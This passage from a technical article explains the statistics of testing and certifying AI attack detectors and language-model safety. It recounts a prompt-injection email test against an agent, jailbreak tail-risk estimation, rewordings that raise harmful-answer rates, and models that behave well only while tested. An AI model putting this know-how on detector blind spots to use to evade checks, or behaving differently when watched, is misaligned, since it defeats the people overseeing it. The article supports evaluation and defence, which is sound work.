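Most senders tried once and gave up. Irarrázaval thinks a patient attacker who exchanged 20 emails with the agent would be more dangerous than one who sent 20 variations at once. Willison was impressed by the result but still advised against using such an agent where an injection could do irreversible damage, because the failed attempts don't guarantee that a more sophisticated one would fail.

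### A million years of testing

Aircraft engineers face much stricter limits, usually no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours. Rushby (2009), in *Software Verification and System Assurance*, explains where this figure comes from. A fleet of 100 aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year for 33 years, accumulates about 10 million hours. If an aircraft can fail catastrophically in 100 different ways, and none of these failures should occur in the life of the fleet, each can have a probability of only about 10⁻⁹ per hour.

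Butler and Finelli, of NASA's Langley Research Center, calculated how long it would take to test software to this kind of standard in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993). They used a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a 10-hour mission, which is equivalent to an average of one failure in 10¹⁰ hours. Testing several copies at once divides the time needed by the number of copies.

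| Copies on test | Expected time until one failure |
| --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,141,550 years |
| 10 | 114,155 years |
| 100 | 11,415 years |
| 10,000 | 114 years |

Such systems are so expensive that there are rarely more than ten copies to test, according to Butler and Finelli. With one copy, a failure-free test at 95% confidence would take about 3.4 million years, three times as long as the table gives.

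Finding and fixing faults does not shorten the wait enough. Butler and Finelli extrapolated from how one program's failure rate changed as its developers removed faults. They estimated that the developers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the required standard, and that the last one alone would take about 340,000 years to appear. Common faults show up early, so each later fault takes longer to find, and fixing it improves the software less. Developers who retrain a detector on every attack that gets through should expect the same pattern.

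### The odds of another clean run

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking how likely the software is to keep working. They assumed that failures occur at a constant but unknown average rate. For an observer with no prior opinion about that rate, the probability of a further t hours without a failure, after t₀ hours without one, is

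P(no failure for another t hours) = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the software has a 91% chance of running another 100 hours without one, a 50% chance of running another 1,000 and a 9% chance of running another 10,000. The chance of another failure-free run of the same length is always 50%, so an observer must see a billion hours without a failure to have an even chance of a billion more.

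The same reasoning applies to counts of attempts. An observer who started out considering every success rate from 0% to 100% equally likely would give a 50% chance that the next 6,000 emails to Irarrázaval's agent would all fail too, if similar people sent them. This is consistent with the limit of 0.05%, because a success rate too low to rule out after 6,000 failed attempts can still produce a success in the next 6,000.

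Other evidence can help, but Littlewood and Strigini found that it adds less than engineers hope. If a development method has produced ten good products out of ten, an observer who started without an opinion should put the chance that the next product is good at 11/12, or about 92%, which is useful but well short of near-certainty. They expected only a modest improvement even from combining a good development record with a long test without failures.

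Later papers often credited Littlewood and Strigini with setting a fixed limit on what testing can establish, such as a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 or 1 in 100,000. The two denied this in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011). Their argument was about how many tests a given claim needs, so the practical limit depends on the system and on how much testing its developer can do. Rushby's figure of about 1 in 10,000 is best read as an estimate of what was feasible for critical software in 2009. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the international safety standard IEC 61508 also describes very high reliability as very difficult to demonstrate by such tests.

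The required failure rate depends on how often the system will be used. Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, compared a nuclear plant's emergency shutdown system, which might be needed 60 times in 30 years, with a critical system installed in a million cars that would make three billion trips in ten years. If the probability of failure per use is 1 in 1,000, the shutdown system has a 94% chance of never failing. Even at 1 in a billion, the car system would have a 5% chance of never failing. A detector that screens for attacks on a large email service is closer to the car system in how often it is used.

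Even a short test can reveal a disastrous fault. Bertolino and Strigini point out that the guidance system of the first Ariane 5 rocket had a defect that was certain to make the mission fail, and one realistic test would have found it.

### What prior belief adds

If a failure-free test has 95% confidence, a detector whose miss rate is above the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing. The share of passing detectors that are above the limit can be much higher. Suppose 100 detectors are tested against a limit of one miss in 1,000. Ten never miss, and the other 90 have miss rates just above the limit. All ten good detectors pass, as do four or five of the others, so nearly a third of those that pass are above the limit. To know the probability that a detector that passed meets the limit, an assessor also needs a prior belief about how good it was likely to be.

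Bayesian inference combines such a belief with the test results. Ordinarily the assessor must assign a probability to every possible failure rate, which few people could justify. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the beliefs that the evidence supports, then assumes the least favourable distribution of failure rates consistent with them.

Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe the method's simplest form. The assessor has prior confidence q that the failure rate is no higher than a strict goal g, and wants to show that it is no higher than a looser limit u. In the least favourable case, the rate is exactly g if the goal was met and just above u if it was not. After n tests without a failure, confidence that the rate is within the limit is at least

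q(1 − g)^n / [q(1 − g)^n + (1 − q)(1 − u)^n]

The table applies this to a detector with a goal of 1 failure in 100,000 and a limit of 1 in 10,000. Supporting that limit with the standard failure-free method would take 30,000 tests.

| Prior confidence that the detector meets the goal | Failure-free tests for 95% confidence in the limit |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | 57,000 |
| 50% | 33,000 |
| 75% | 21,000 |
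| 90% | 8,300 |

Strong prior evidence, such as a good record for earlier versions of the detector against similar attacks, can therefore replace most of the testing. Relying on it is dangerous if the prior confidence is too high. Suppose an assessor claims 90% prior confidence and stops at 95% after 8,300 tests without a failure. The 95% looks like a test result, although most of it came from the prior. If the evidence justified only 50% prior confidence, the correct figure after the tests is 68%, and if it justified only 10%, the correct figure is 19%.

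The method also requires many more tests when the assessor's beliefs are vague. In *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, Salako and Muhammad (2025) calculated how many tests would justify 99% confidence that software will work on each of its next 46 uses. An assessor who considers all failure rates equally likely needs 4,602 tests without a failure. If the assessor specifies only the probabilities that this belief gives to three ranges of failure rates, the worst case requires about 39,000 to 47,000 such tests, depending on the ranges.

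Failures raise these numbers further. With all rates equally likely, the total rises from 4,602 tests to 9,229 after one failure and 13,855 after two. These totals assume that repairing the fault leaves the failure rate unchanged. Salako and Muhammad cite earlier work showing that fixing the fault and restarting the count from zero is less cautious. Retraining a detector is a particularly uncertain repair, because it can change decisions on inputs unrelated to the attack that got through.

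For extremely low failure rates, Salako and Muhammad say that the assessor's prior will still strongly influence the answer. Some engineers therefore argue that very simple software might contain no faults, and they assign a probability to that. This argument might apply to a short program that blocks any answer containing a particular password, but it doesn't apply to a machine-learning detector, because its developers already know that it makes mistakes.

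### What carries over to detectors

Statistical testing has four main conditions. Test inputs must occur with the same probabilities as in real use, each test must be independent of the others, someone must judge every outcome correctly, and the system and its environment must stay the same after testing.

Running enough tests, which was impractical for the aircraft engineers, is seldom the main problem for detectors. A detector that processes 1,000 inputs a second could complete three billion tests in 35 days on one machine, or in under an hour on 1,000 machines. Methods that concentrate on likely failures can reduce the number of tests needed. Testing a complete agent costs more. Irarrázaval paid about $500 in computing charges for the 6,000 emails, so three million would cost about $250,000 at the same rate.

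Butler and Finelli recognised that testing becomes feasible when a system can process test inputs much faster than it receives them in use. If a system received one input a month but each test took a tenth of a second, their million years of testing would take 16 days. They also warned that someone has to decide whether each answer is correct, which often takes longer than producing it.

The method works best for false alarms. An email provider can replay millions of its users' ordinary messages, and honest users do not usually write emails to exploit the detector. Testing 300,000 harmless messages without a false alarm would support a false-positive rate below 1 in 100,000, the rate that Axelsson thought intrusion detection needed. The test messages must still match the traffic of the product's own users, which will change over time.

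### Attackers do not sample at random

An attacker searches for inputs that software handles badly, whereas the temperature and pressure in a reactor are not chosen to make its shutdown software fail. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from large software systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. Such a fault hardly matters in ordinary use, but someone who knows how to trigger it can do so on the first try.

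Random testing can bound a detector's average miss rate, but it can't rule out a rare type of attack that the detector always misses. If a detector catches all of a million randomly chosen attacks, its average miss rate is below 3 in a million at 95% confidence. It might still miss every attack of a type that makes up 2 in a million of the test distribution.

Testing each known type separately helps. Showing with 95% confidence that a detector misses no more than 1 in 1,000 of a single type takes about 3,000 tests without a failure, or 150,000 for 50 types. Showing with 95% confidence that all 50 types meet that limit takes about 6,900 failure-free tests per type, or 345,000 in total. A detector can run that many in a few minutes, but the results don't cover types that nobody has thought of.

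Attackers can also change their methods after the test. Singh (2026) argues in *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* that a test supports claims about the behaviour tested, but not about an adversary who later changes that behaviour.

### Variants of one attack

Testers can easily turn a few attacks into a large test set by rewording, translating or re-encoding them. Suppose they generate 2,000 variants of each of 500 attacks, and the detector catches all one million. If the variants were independent, the upper limit on the miss rate would be 3 in a million. If all variants of an attack have the same outcome, the test contains only 500 independent results and the limit is 0.6%, or 2,000 times higher. The correct limit is usually somewhere between the two, so a useful report would give the number of both original attacks and variants.

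Doubts about independence can make a longer run of clean tests less convincing. Salako and Zhao allow for correlated outcomes, where a system that passes one test will probably pass the next. Suppose the assessor with 75% prior confidence in the table above assigns 5 of the remaining 25 percentage points to an extreme case, in which the detector's miss rate is just above the limit but every test has the same outcome as the first. Worst-case confidence that the miss rate is within the limit peaks at about 90% after 40,000 clean tests, then falls to 43% after 300,000.

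The fall happens because a detector with a miss rate of 1 in 100,000 should miss about three attacks in 300,000. Seeing none makes it more likely that something is wrong with the test. The test attacks might be too easy, or the scoring program might be failing to register misses. Part of the fall comes from the method's pessimistic assumption that a good detector only just meets its goal, when it could be much better. Still, testers who see no failure in a very long run have good reason to check their test setup. Salako and Zhao found that a few isolated failures can sometimes justify more confidence than none, because they are evidence that the outcomes do not all depend on one another.

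### Labels less accurate than the detector

To count a detector's misses, testers need to know which inputs are attacks. Measuring a very low miss rate requires extremely accurate labels. Littlewood and Strigini noted in 2011 that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so doubts about the test equipment and how each result is judged had become more important.

Suppose a detector has a true miss rate of 1 in 100,000 and a false-positive rate of 1%. A company tests it on one million files labelled as malware, but 0.1% of those files are actually harmless.

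| What the files really are | Number | Not flagged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Malware | 999,000 | 10 |
| Harmless files labelled as malware | 1,000 | 990 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |

The company counts 1,000 misses and reports a miss rate of 1 in 1,000, which is 100 times too high. In 990 of the 1,000 cases, the detector was right and the label was wrong. Testing the detector on more files with labels of the same quality would only measure the labelling errors more precisely.

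The company can correct most of this by having analysts examine the 1,000 apparent misses. At 15 minutes each, that would take 250 hours. But if the analysts mistake 1% of the harmless files for malware, they will wrongly count about ten of them as misses, and the corrected miss rate will still be about twice the true one.

The opposite error, labelling malicious files as harmless, is more dangerous because it hides misses. Suppose the company collects a million malicious files and uses an older detector to choose which ones to test. The older detector fails to recognise 1,000 of them, so the company labels them harmless and leaves them out. If the new detector learned from the older one's labels, it may miss the same files. If it does, but catches the other 999,000, the test shows no misses for an analyst to examine, and the company claims a miss rate below 3 in a million. The true rate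 is 1 in 1,000, more than 300 times the claimed limit.

Testers can look for hidden misses by planting known ones. If the scoring program registers all 300 planted misses, it overlooks at most about 1% of misses like those, at 95% confidence. The planted misses have to come from a source that does not share the detector's weaknesses, such as people who found attacks by hand.

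## Estimating failure rates too small to count

A failure-free test gives only an upper limit on the failure rate. To estimate the rate itself, testers need to see failures, and an estimate based on k failures has a relative standard error of about 1/√k. Measuring a rate of 1 in a million to within about 10% therefore takes 100 failures, or roughly 100 million random tests. A fast detector can run that many in about a day, but testing a complete agent this way would cost millions of dollars. Several methods reduce the number of tests needed by producing failures more often than they would naturally occur, then adjusting the estimate to account for the higher frequency.

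### Importance sampling

In importance sampling, testers draw inputs from a distribution in which failures are more common, then count each failure for less. Let P(x) be the probability of attack x in use and Q(x) its probability in the test. As before, miss(x) is 1 for a miss and 0 otherwise. After n tests,

estimated miss rate = (1/n) × Σ [P(xᵢ) / Q(xᵢ)] × miss(xᵢ)

If testers draw an attack 500 times as often as it would occur in use, a miss on it counts 1/500 as much. Over many repetitions of the test, the average estimate approaches the true miss rate, provided each attack the detector misses has some chance of being drawn.

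Suppose one attack email in 1,000 has an encrypted attachment, and the detector misses 1% of these and nothing else. The true miss rate is 1 in 100,000. The testers suspect that encryption causes misses, so they use it in half of their 10,000 test emails, which is 500 times its natural share. They see about 50 misses and estimate the miss rate as 50 × (1/500) / 10,000, or 1 in 100,000. With random testing, they would need about five million emails to see 50 misses.

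Now suppose the detector also misses every email that hides its text in an image, and that these make up one attack in 10,000. The true miss rate is then 11 in 100,000. The testers don't know about this weakness, so such emails can turn up only among the 5,000 they draw from ordinary attacks. There is a 61% chance that none does. In that case the testers still report 1 in 100,000, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.7 to 1.3 in 100,000, although the true rate is 11 times as high.

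If one of these emails turns up, it has a weight of about 2 and the estimate jumps to 21 in 100,000. The estimates are right on average because a minority of very high ones offsets a majority of very low ones. But a company usually runs its test once, and the narrow confidence interval reflects only the kinds of failure it happened to find. If the testers had used only encrypted attachments, they would never have found the second weakness, however many emails they sent.

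### Learning where a system fails

Importance sampling works well only if someone knows roughly where the failures are. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues at DeepMind (2018) trained a neural network to predict this. They tested a simulated car that failed if it hit a wall and a simulated human figure that failed if it fell over. After training, the figure fell in only about one episode in 110,000, too rarely for a predictor to learn from. The researchers therefore trained the predictor on failures of earlier, weaker versions, which they had recorded during training anyway.

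To search for a failure, their program draws many random starting conditions and runs the one with the highest predicted failure probability f(x). To estimate the failure rate, it draws starting conditions in proportion to P(x) × √f(x) and reweights the results as above. The square root gives the most precise estimate when chance also affects the outcome. If one of two equally common starting conditions is 100 times as likely to cause a failure, it gets 10 times as many tests.

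| Episodes needed | Car | Human figure |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First failure, random testing (median) | 1,000 | 110,000 |
| First failure, learned search (median) | 5 | 33 |
| Failure rate within a factor of 3, random testing | 11,000 | 510,000 |
| Failure rate within a factor of 3, learned sampling | 750 | 15,000 |

The search needed 198 times fewer episodes to find a first failure for the car and 3,100 times fewer for the figure. Estimating the failure rate needed only 14 and 34 times fewer episodes, because an estimate has to cover every kind of failure, not just the first one found. The estimates in the last two rows fell within the stated range 95% of the time.

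Random testing could easily have missed the failures, because the figure had a 91% chance of completing 10,000 random episodes without falling. When the researchers compared 50 versions of the figure, random testing found no failures in 36 of them, so it could not rank those 36. With the learned method, they picked a version more than three times as reliable.

Uesato and colleagues also tried a simpler search, in which they reran the starting conditions that had caused failures during training. This was often much faster than random testing. But for one of the five human figures, none of those conditions caused a failure any more, although the figure still fell under others. A developer who tests a retrained detector only on attacks that got past earlier versions could miss its remaining failures in the same way.

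The learned method can fail in a similar way. If the final system has a weakness that earlier versions did not show, the predictor may give it a low probability, and the estimate will often be too low. The researchers suggest also running random tests and using the estimate from those if they find several failures. This at most doubles the amount of testing, but it helps only with failures common enough for random tests to find.

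### Multilevel splitting

The human figure either falls or stays up, so a successful episode reveals little about how close the figure came to falling. A detector's score is more informative because it shows how close an attack came to getting through. Multilevel splitting, which Kahn and Harris described in 1951 in work on particle transmission, uses such a score to break a rare event into a sequence of less rare ones.

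Choose a series of falling levels that ends at the detector's threshold t, so that L₁ > L₂ > … > L_K = t. An attack that gets through has a score s below t and therefore below every earlier level, so

P(s < t) = P(s < L₁) × P(s < L₂, given s < L₁) × … × P(s < t, given s < L_(K−1))

In the adaptive version, the program sets the levels as it goes:

1. Draw 1,000 random attacks and score them.
2. Set L₁ so that the 100 lowest-scoring attacks fall below it. The first probability is then 1 in 10.
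3. Discard the other 900 and copy the survivors at random until there are 1,000 again.
4. Make many small random changes to each copy, rejecting any that would bring its score back up to L₁ or higher. A further rule for accepting changes keeps common attacks common and rare ones rare.
5. Set the next level in the same way and repeat until the level reaches t.

If this takes five rounds, each with a probability of 1 in 10, the miss rate is 1 in 100,000. Ten rounds would reach 1 in 10 billion with about twice the work, whereas random testing would need 100,000 times as many tests.

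Webb, Rainforth and colleagues (2018), in *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness*, tested splitting on a small network that predicts whether two cars will collide. Earlier researchers had written 500 properties for the network and proved that 172 of them can be violated and the other 328 cannot. Random sampling, with 10 billion inputs per property, found no violation for eight of the 172. Splitting found violations for all 172, and neither method reported a false violation. A typical splitting run took about three seconds, compared with three minutes for random sampling.

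The method also worked on an image classifier with about two million parameters, where its estimates agreed with random sampling when failure rates were high enough for sampling to measure. Webb and colleagues added a stopping rule because, if no failure exists, the program would keep lowering the level forever. The program now stops and reports zero once the running estimate drops below a chosen minimum. This zero is a statistical estimate and does not prove that failure is impossible.

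Errors in the separate steps multiply. If each of five probabilities is 20% too low, the final estimate is only about a third of the true rate. A bigger danger is a weakness that doesn't lower the scores of similar attacks. Suppose a detector gives every attack a score near 1 unless it contains one particular phrase, which drops the score to 0. Attacks that lack only that phrase score no lower than any others, so the program is no more likely to keep them, and it will probably settle on some other group of low-scoring attacks.

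A small change to an image's pixels usually leaves the subject recognisable, but changing a few words can turn a phishing email into a harmless one. Testers who don't check for this may count harmless emails as missed attacks.

### Rare outputs of language models

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied these methods to language models. They estimated how often a random input would make a particular token the model's top choice for the next token. So they could check the estimates, they used very small models and simple kinds of input, such as random strings of English words or Python code. They ran about 4.3 billion random inputs of each kind and selected tokens that were the top choice between once in 100,000 and once in a billion times. Each estimation method was then limited to 65,536 model runs.

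Two of the methods used importance sampling, favouring input tokens that raised the target token's score. Another split the model's internal activation for each sample into two parts, assumed that the parts were independent, and combined every first part with every second part. This turned 65,536 real samples into about 4.3 billion artificial ones.

Importance sampling gave the best results overall, and both approaches beat random sampling. But importance sampling tends to return zero when every input that triggers the output is hard to find. Wu and Hilton give the extreme example of a model that computes a cryptographic hash, which turns each input into a scrambled code. Nobody can feasibly find an input that produces a given code, but the code's probability is easy to estimate because the codes behave like random numbers.

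Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, challenge how Wu and Hilton compared the methods in 2024. The 2024 study's score could not handle estimates of zero, so Wu and Hilton first adjusted each method's output with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which a developer who needed an estimate would not have. Parulekar and Liu propose a score that accepts zeros and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

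They also applied multilevel splitting to the activations, using the target token's lead over its closest rival as the score. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, splitting beat all the older methods on two of the three models and tied with the recombination method on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, the recombination method did better because its estimates are usually too high. Someone certifying a security system might reasonably prefer that bias. Splitting explores a simplified statistical model of the activations, and some of its estimates were far too low where that model fitted badly.

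All this work concerns single tokens, but whether a jailbreak does harm depends on the whole answer. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model gives a harmful answer to one fixed request. Chatbots choose their words partly at random, so a request they nearly always refuse may occasionally work. The researchers sent 313 harmful requests, without any jailbreak, to five small open models. Llama-3.1-8B's most likely answer was harmful for 1.6% of the requests. When the researchers randomly sampled 10,000 answers to each request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer.

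Some of that rise may come from errors by the judge, which was another language model. If the judge wrongly labelled one in 10,000 harmless answers as harmful, it would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests even if the tested model never gave a harmful one. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that such judges make mistakes.

To avoid generating 10,000 answers each time, the researchers made an unsafe copy of the model by adding a fixed set of numbers to its activations, which made it refuse less. They drew answers from this copy and gave each harmful one the weight

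probability of the answer from the original model / probability of the answer from the unsafe copy

Both probabilities are easy to compute because a language model assigns a probability to every token it writes. If the copy differs too much from the original, a few answers get very large weights and the estimate becomes unreliable. The researchers therefore blended the two models, or used the copy to write only the beginning of an answer, and chose the settings with a trial run on some of the requests.

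The method matched the estimates from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to measure rates of about 1 in 10,000. The comparison excluded requests for which 10,000 plain samples had produced no harmful answer, so it is not good evidence for the much lower rates the paper also reports, such as 5 in a trillion. The method requires access to the model's weights, so a developer can use it but an outside tester usually can't.

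### Forecasting from a small test to deployment

A developer may have 1,000 test queries and expect millions in use, where the most dangerous query will probably be worse than any in the test. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, estimate how much worse. For each test query, they measure the probability that the model responds with the unwanted behaviour. They define Q(n) as the probability that only one query in n exceeds, and use extreme-value theory, the statistics of maximums, to argue that for large n

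−ln Q(n) = a × n^(−b)

This has the same form as the power law for repeated jailbreak attempts, but it describes the worst single query instead of the share of targets broken. The researchers fit a and b to the ten highest probabilities in the test, then extend the line.

Suppose the law gives a failure rate of 1 in a million for the worst query in 100 and 1 in 10,000 for the worst in 1,000. It would then predict 1 in 460 for the worst query in 10,000 and 1 in 60 for the worst in 100,000. Small errors grow as the forecast extends to rarer queries. If the second rate were 3 in 100,000 instead of 1 in 10,000, the forecast for the worst query in 100,000 would fall from 1 in 60 to 1 in 370.

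The main experiments used queries that a language model wrote to get instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The researchers made forecasts from 100 to 1,000 queries and compared them with the results for 10,000 to 90,000 queries.

| | Extreme-value method | Simpler method (log-normal curve) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average error for the worst query | factor of 50 | factor of 250 |
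| Forecasts that were too low | 34% | 72% |

The extreme-value forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000. A minority of very bad forecasts therefore accounts for most of the average error, which was a factor of 50. If both figures cover the same forecasts, the other 28% must have been wrong by a factor of at least 3,000 on average. Jones and colleagues also forecast the chance of at least one bad answer among up to 500,000 queries. Their forecasts from 1,000 test queries were wrong by a factor of 20 on average.

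Most of these tests measured the probability that the model would output one fixed sentence of instructions, because this can be calculated in a single run. A real model could give the same information in many other ways. In a smaller experiment, the researchers sampled whole answers and checked them for a keyword. The average error fell to a factor of about 1.5, though this experiment used only 10,000 queries in total.

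Angell and colleagues made their estimates for harmful answers of any wording instead of for one fixed sentence. They had a language model reword 309 harmful requests 25 times each, and used 30% of the resulting 7,725 queries to predict the worst query among the rest. The predictions were accurate, but the test was easier because it extrapolated only from about 2,300 queries to 5,400, while Jones and colleagues often forecast for a hundred times as many queries as they had tested. The split also appears to have been random, which would be a form of leakage because versions of nearly every request would be in both parts.

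### When attackers choose the distribution

All these methods estimate a failure rate for inputs from a distribution that the tester has chosen. The importance-sampling weights show how far such a rate can carry over to an attacker. Suppose the attacker sends no input more than K times as often as it occurs in the tester's distribution. Then

attacker's success rate ≤ K × miss rate under the tester's distribution

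In the email example, encrypted attachments occurred in one attack in 1,000. If criminals start to encrypt every attachment, K is 1,000, and with a miss rate of 1 in 100,000, at most 1% of their emails can get through. If they all hide their text in images instead, K is 10,000. With the true miss rate of 11 in 100,000, the limit is then 110%, which rules nothing out, and every email gets through.

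Language models can be just as sensitive to the choice of input. Angell and colleagues estimated that Phi-4, a small model from Microsoft, would answer a question about the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes about once in a million tries. They also tested 25 rewordings that kept the meaning and used no jailbreak, and for one of these the estimate was 19%. An attacker who found that wording would need about five tries on average to get an answer. The one-in-a-million estimate could be accurate for the original question and still be almost useless for predicting this attacker's chance of success.

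Webb and colleagues warn that their method may be unsuitable against an effective adversary, because the inputs that cause failures can be too rare for it to find. Jones and colleagues assume that test queries and later queries come from the same distribution, and their simulated attackers do not adapt. A tester could partly fix this by treating each complete run of an adaptive attack program as one sample. The measured success rate would apply only to that program and that limit on attempts, and a better program could succeed more often.

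Another option is a distribution so broad that it includes everything an attacker might send. Wu and Hilton suggest this for detecting a model that behaves well only while it is being tested. However, the estimates would have to be extremely low. Their models have a vocabulary of 48,262 tokens, which allows about 10⁹⁴ different prompts of 20 tokens. If all were equally likely, a single prompt that always caused a failure would raise the failure rate by only 1 in 10⁹⁴. Wu and Hilton could check their estimates only down to about 1 in a billion.

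## What mathematical certificates guarantee

A robustness certificate doesn't depend on a distribution of test inputs, because it covers every input in a defined set, however rare. For a classifier f and an input x, it is a proof that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in N(x)

where N(x) is a set of altered versions of x, such as all images within a certain distance of it. If a detector flags a malicious file and has a certificate for it, no change within N(x) will get the file through, whatever the attacker knows and however often they try. The certificate says nothing about changes outside N(x).

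Most methods either prove that no allowed change alters the label or give no answer, so an input without a certificate may still be safe. Researchers usually report certified accuracy, the share of test inputs that the classifier labels correctly and that have a certificate covering changes up to a given size. Although each certificate is a proof about one input, certified accuracy is an average over a test set.

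### Randomized smoothing

The most widely applicable method turns an ordinary classifier into one that is easier to reason about. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, gave the version that most later work builds on. For a classifier with two labels, it works as follows:

1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each. The noise is normally distributed with standard deviation σ.
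2. Run the ordinary classifier on every copy and count the labels. The smoothed classifier's answer is the most common label.
3. From the count, calculate a lower confidence bound p on the probability that a noisy copy gets this label.
4. If p is above 1/2, the certified radius is R = σ × Φ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the normal curve. Cohen and colleagues used 100 copies to pick the label and 100,000 new ones to calculate the bound.

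Suppose σ is 0.5 and 99,100 of the 100,000 copies get the same label. The lower bound at 99.9% confidence is about 0.99, and Φ⁻¹(0.99) is 2.326, so

R = 0.5 × 2.326 ≈ 1.16

Distance here is the square root of the sum of the squared changes in pixel brightness, with brightness measured from 0 to 1. For example, a radius of 1.16 covers changing each of 1,000 pixels by about 9 out of 255 brightness levels.

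The proof compares two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original image and one around the attacked image. If the attacker moves the image a distance d that is small compared with the noise, the clouds overlap heavily, so most of the votes can't change. Cohen and colleagues worked out which classifier would lose the most votes and showed that, even for that one, the label keeps a share of at least

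Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − d/σ)

In the example, this share is 63% at a distance of 1 and falls to 50% at 1.16, where the majority could change. The argument uses only the classifier's vote count, so it works for a neural network of any size. It also gives the largest radius that anyone could prove from the vote count alone.

The certificate can be wrong because the vote count comes from a random sample. Cohen and colleagues accepted an error probability of up to 0.1% per certificate, which allows about 1,000 false certificates in a million. That would be far too many for a claim about misses at a rate of one in a million. Reducing the error probability to one in a million lowers the radius in the example only to about 1.15.

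Large radii require much more computation. Even if all 100,000 copies agree, the radius can't exceed about 3.8σ, or 1.9 in the example, and ten times as many copies would raise that limit only to 2.2. More noise also allows larger radii, but it makes the images harder to classify. The table gives results for ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 categories, with the best noise level for each radius.

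| Radius | Certified accuracy | Accuracy without an attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 49% | 67% |
| 1.0 | 37% | 57% |
| 2.0 | 19% | 57% |
| 3.0 | 12% | 44% |

Each ImageNet certificate took 110 seconds. At that speed, a service screening a million images a day would need almost 1,300 graphics cards to certify them all. Labelling an image without a certificate took only 0.15 seconds with 100 copies, but the classifier then abstained on 12% of images. An attacker can also cause abstentions by pushing an image close to an even vote, so the operator has to decide whether an abstention counts as an alarm.

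### Bounds calculated from the network itself

Other methods examine the network's calculations instead of sampling its outputs, so their certificates have no error probability. Interval bound propagation replaces each number in the network with a range. If a unit computes 2a − b, where a lies between 0.4 and 0.6 and b between 0.1 and 0.3, its output must lie between 0.5 and 1.1. Repeating this layer by layer gives a range for the final score. If the lowest score in that range is above the detector's threshold, the detector flags every altered input in the set.

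Interval arithmetic often gives ranges that are much too wide. A unit that subtracts a from itself always outputs 0, but interval arithmetic treats the two copies as unrelated and gives −0.2 to 0.2. Such errors can grow over many layers until the final range is useless. Convex relaxation, a related method, tracks some of the relationships between numbers and usually gives tighter bounds. According to *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025), a critique of certified robustness from the machine-learning conference ICML, both methods require special training, restrict the network's design and need too much time and memory for complex models.

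A Lipschitz bound is a number L such that moving the input a distance d changes the score by at most L × d. If a file's score is 0.3 above the threshold and L is 2, no change smaller than 0.15 can bring the score below the threshold. The check is quick once L is known, but a useful L is hard to find. Multiplying the bounds of the separate layers gives a valid L, but usually one much larger than necessary. Ten layers with a bound of 3 each give an L of 59,049, which reduces the certified distance for the same file to about 0.000005. Designers can build networks that keep L small, but this lowers accuracy somewhat. Cullen and colleagues note that such networks can produce certificates ten times faster than randomized smoothing, though the certified distances are often smaller.

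### Edits to malware

These distances suit images, because making a pixel slightly brighter still leaves a valid image. The bytes of a program are codes, so adding 0.07 to one of them doesn't produce a file. Inserting a single byte at the start shifts every later byte by one place, so a tiny edit counts as a large change when measured position by position.

In *RS-Del*, Huang, Marchant and colleagues (2023) therefore measure change by edit distance, the smallest number of single-byte insertions, deletions and substitutions that turn one file into the other. Their method resembles randomized smoothing but deletes bytes at random instead of adding noise. At their preferred setting, each byte has a 99.5% chance of deletion, so the classifier receives only about 0.5% of the file. The smoothed classifier again takes a vote over many such copies.

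Substitutions show most simply why this works. If an attacker replaces r bytes, the chance that random deletion removes all of them is 0.995^r. When it does, the remaining bytes are the same as they would have been without the attack. If a share μ of the original file's copies get the label "malware", the attacked file's share is therefore at least

μ − 1 + 0.995^r

With μ close to 1 and r = 128, this is about 53%, so the detector still flags the file. At 139 bytes it drops below 50% and the guarantee ends. Huang and colleagues prove that the same limit holds when the attacker also inserts and deletes bytes.

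The method was tested on two collections of Windows programs, with MalConv, a well-known neural network, as the ordinary classifier. The table gives the median certified radius over the test files.

| Collection | Chance of deleting each byte | Accuracy without an attack | Certified radius |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sleipnir2 | 0% (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none |
| Sleipnir2 | 99% | 98.1% | 68 bytes |
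| Sleipnir2 | 99.5% | 96.5% | 137 bytes |
| Sleipnir2 | 99.9% | 83.7% | 688 bytes |
| VTFeed | 0% (ordinary MalConv) | 98.9% | none |
| VTFeed | 97% | 92.1% | 22 bytes |
| VTFeed | 99% | 86.9% | 68 bytes |

Certified accuracy on Sleipnir2 was 91% at 128 bytes. That figure covers both harmless files and malware, so it isn't a certified detection rate. Since attackers rarely want a harmless file flagged, Huang and colleagues also tried a lower voting threshold for malware. This raised the median radius for malicious files to as much as 582 bytes without reducing accuracy.

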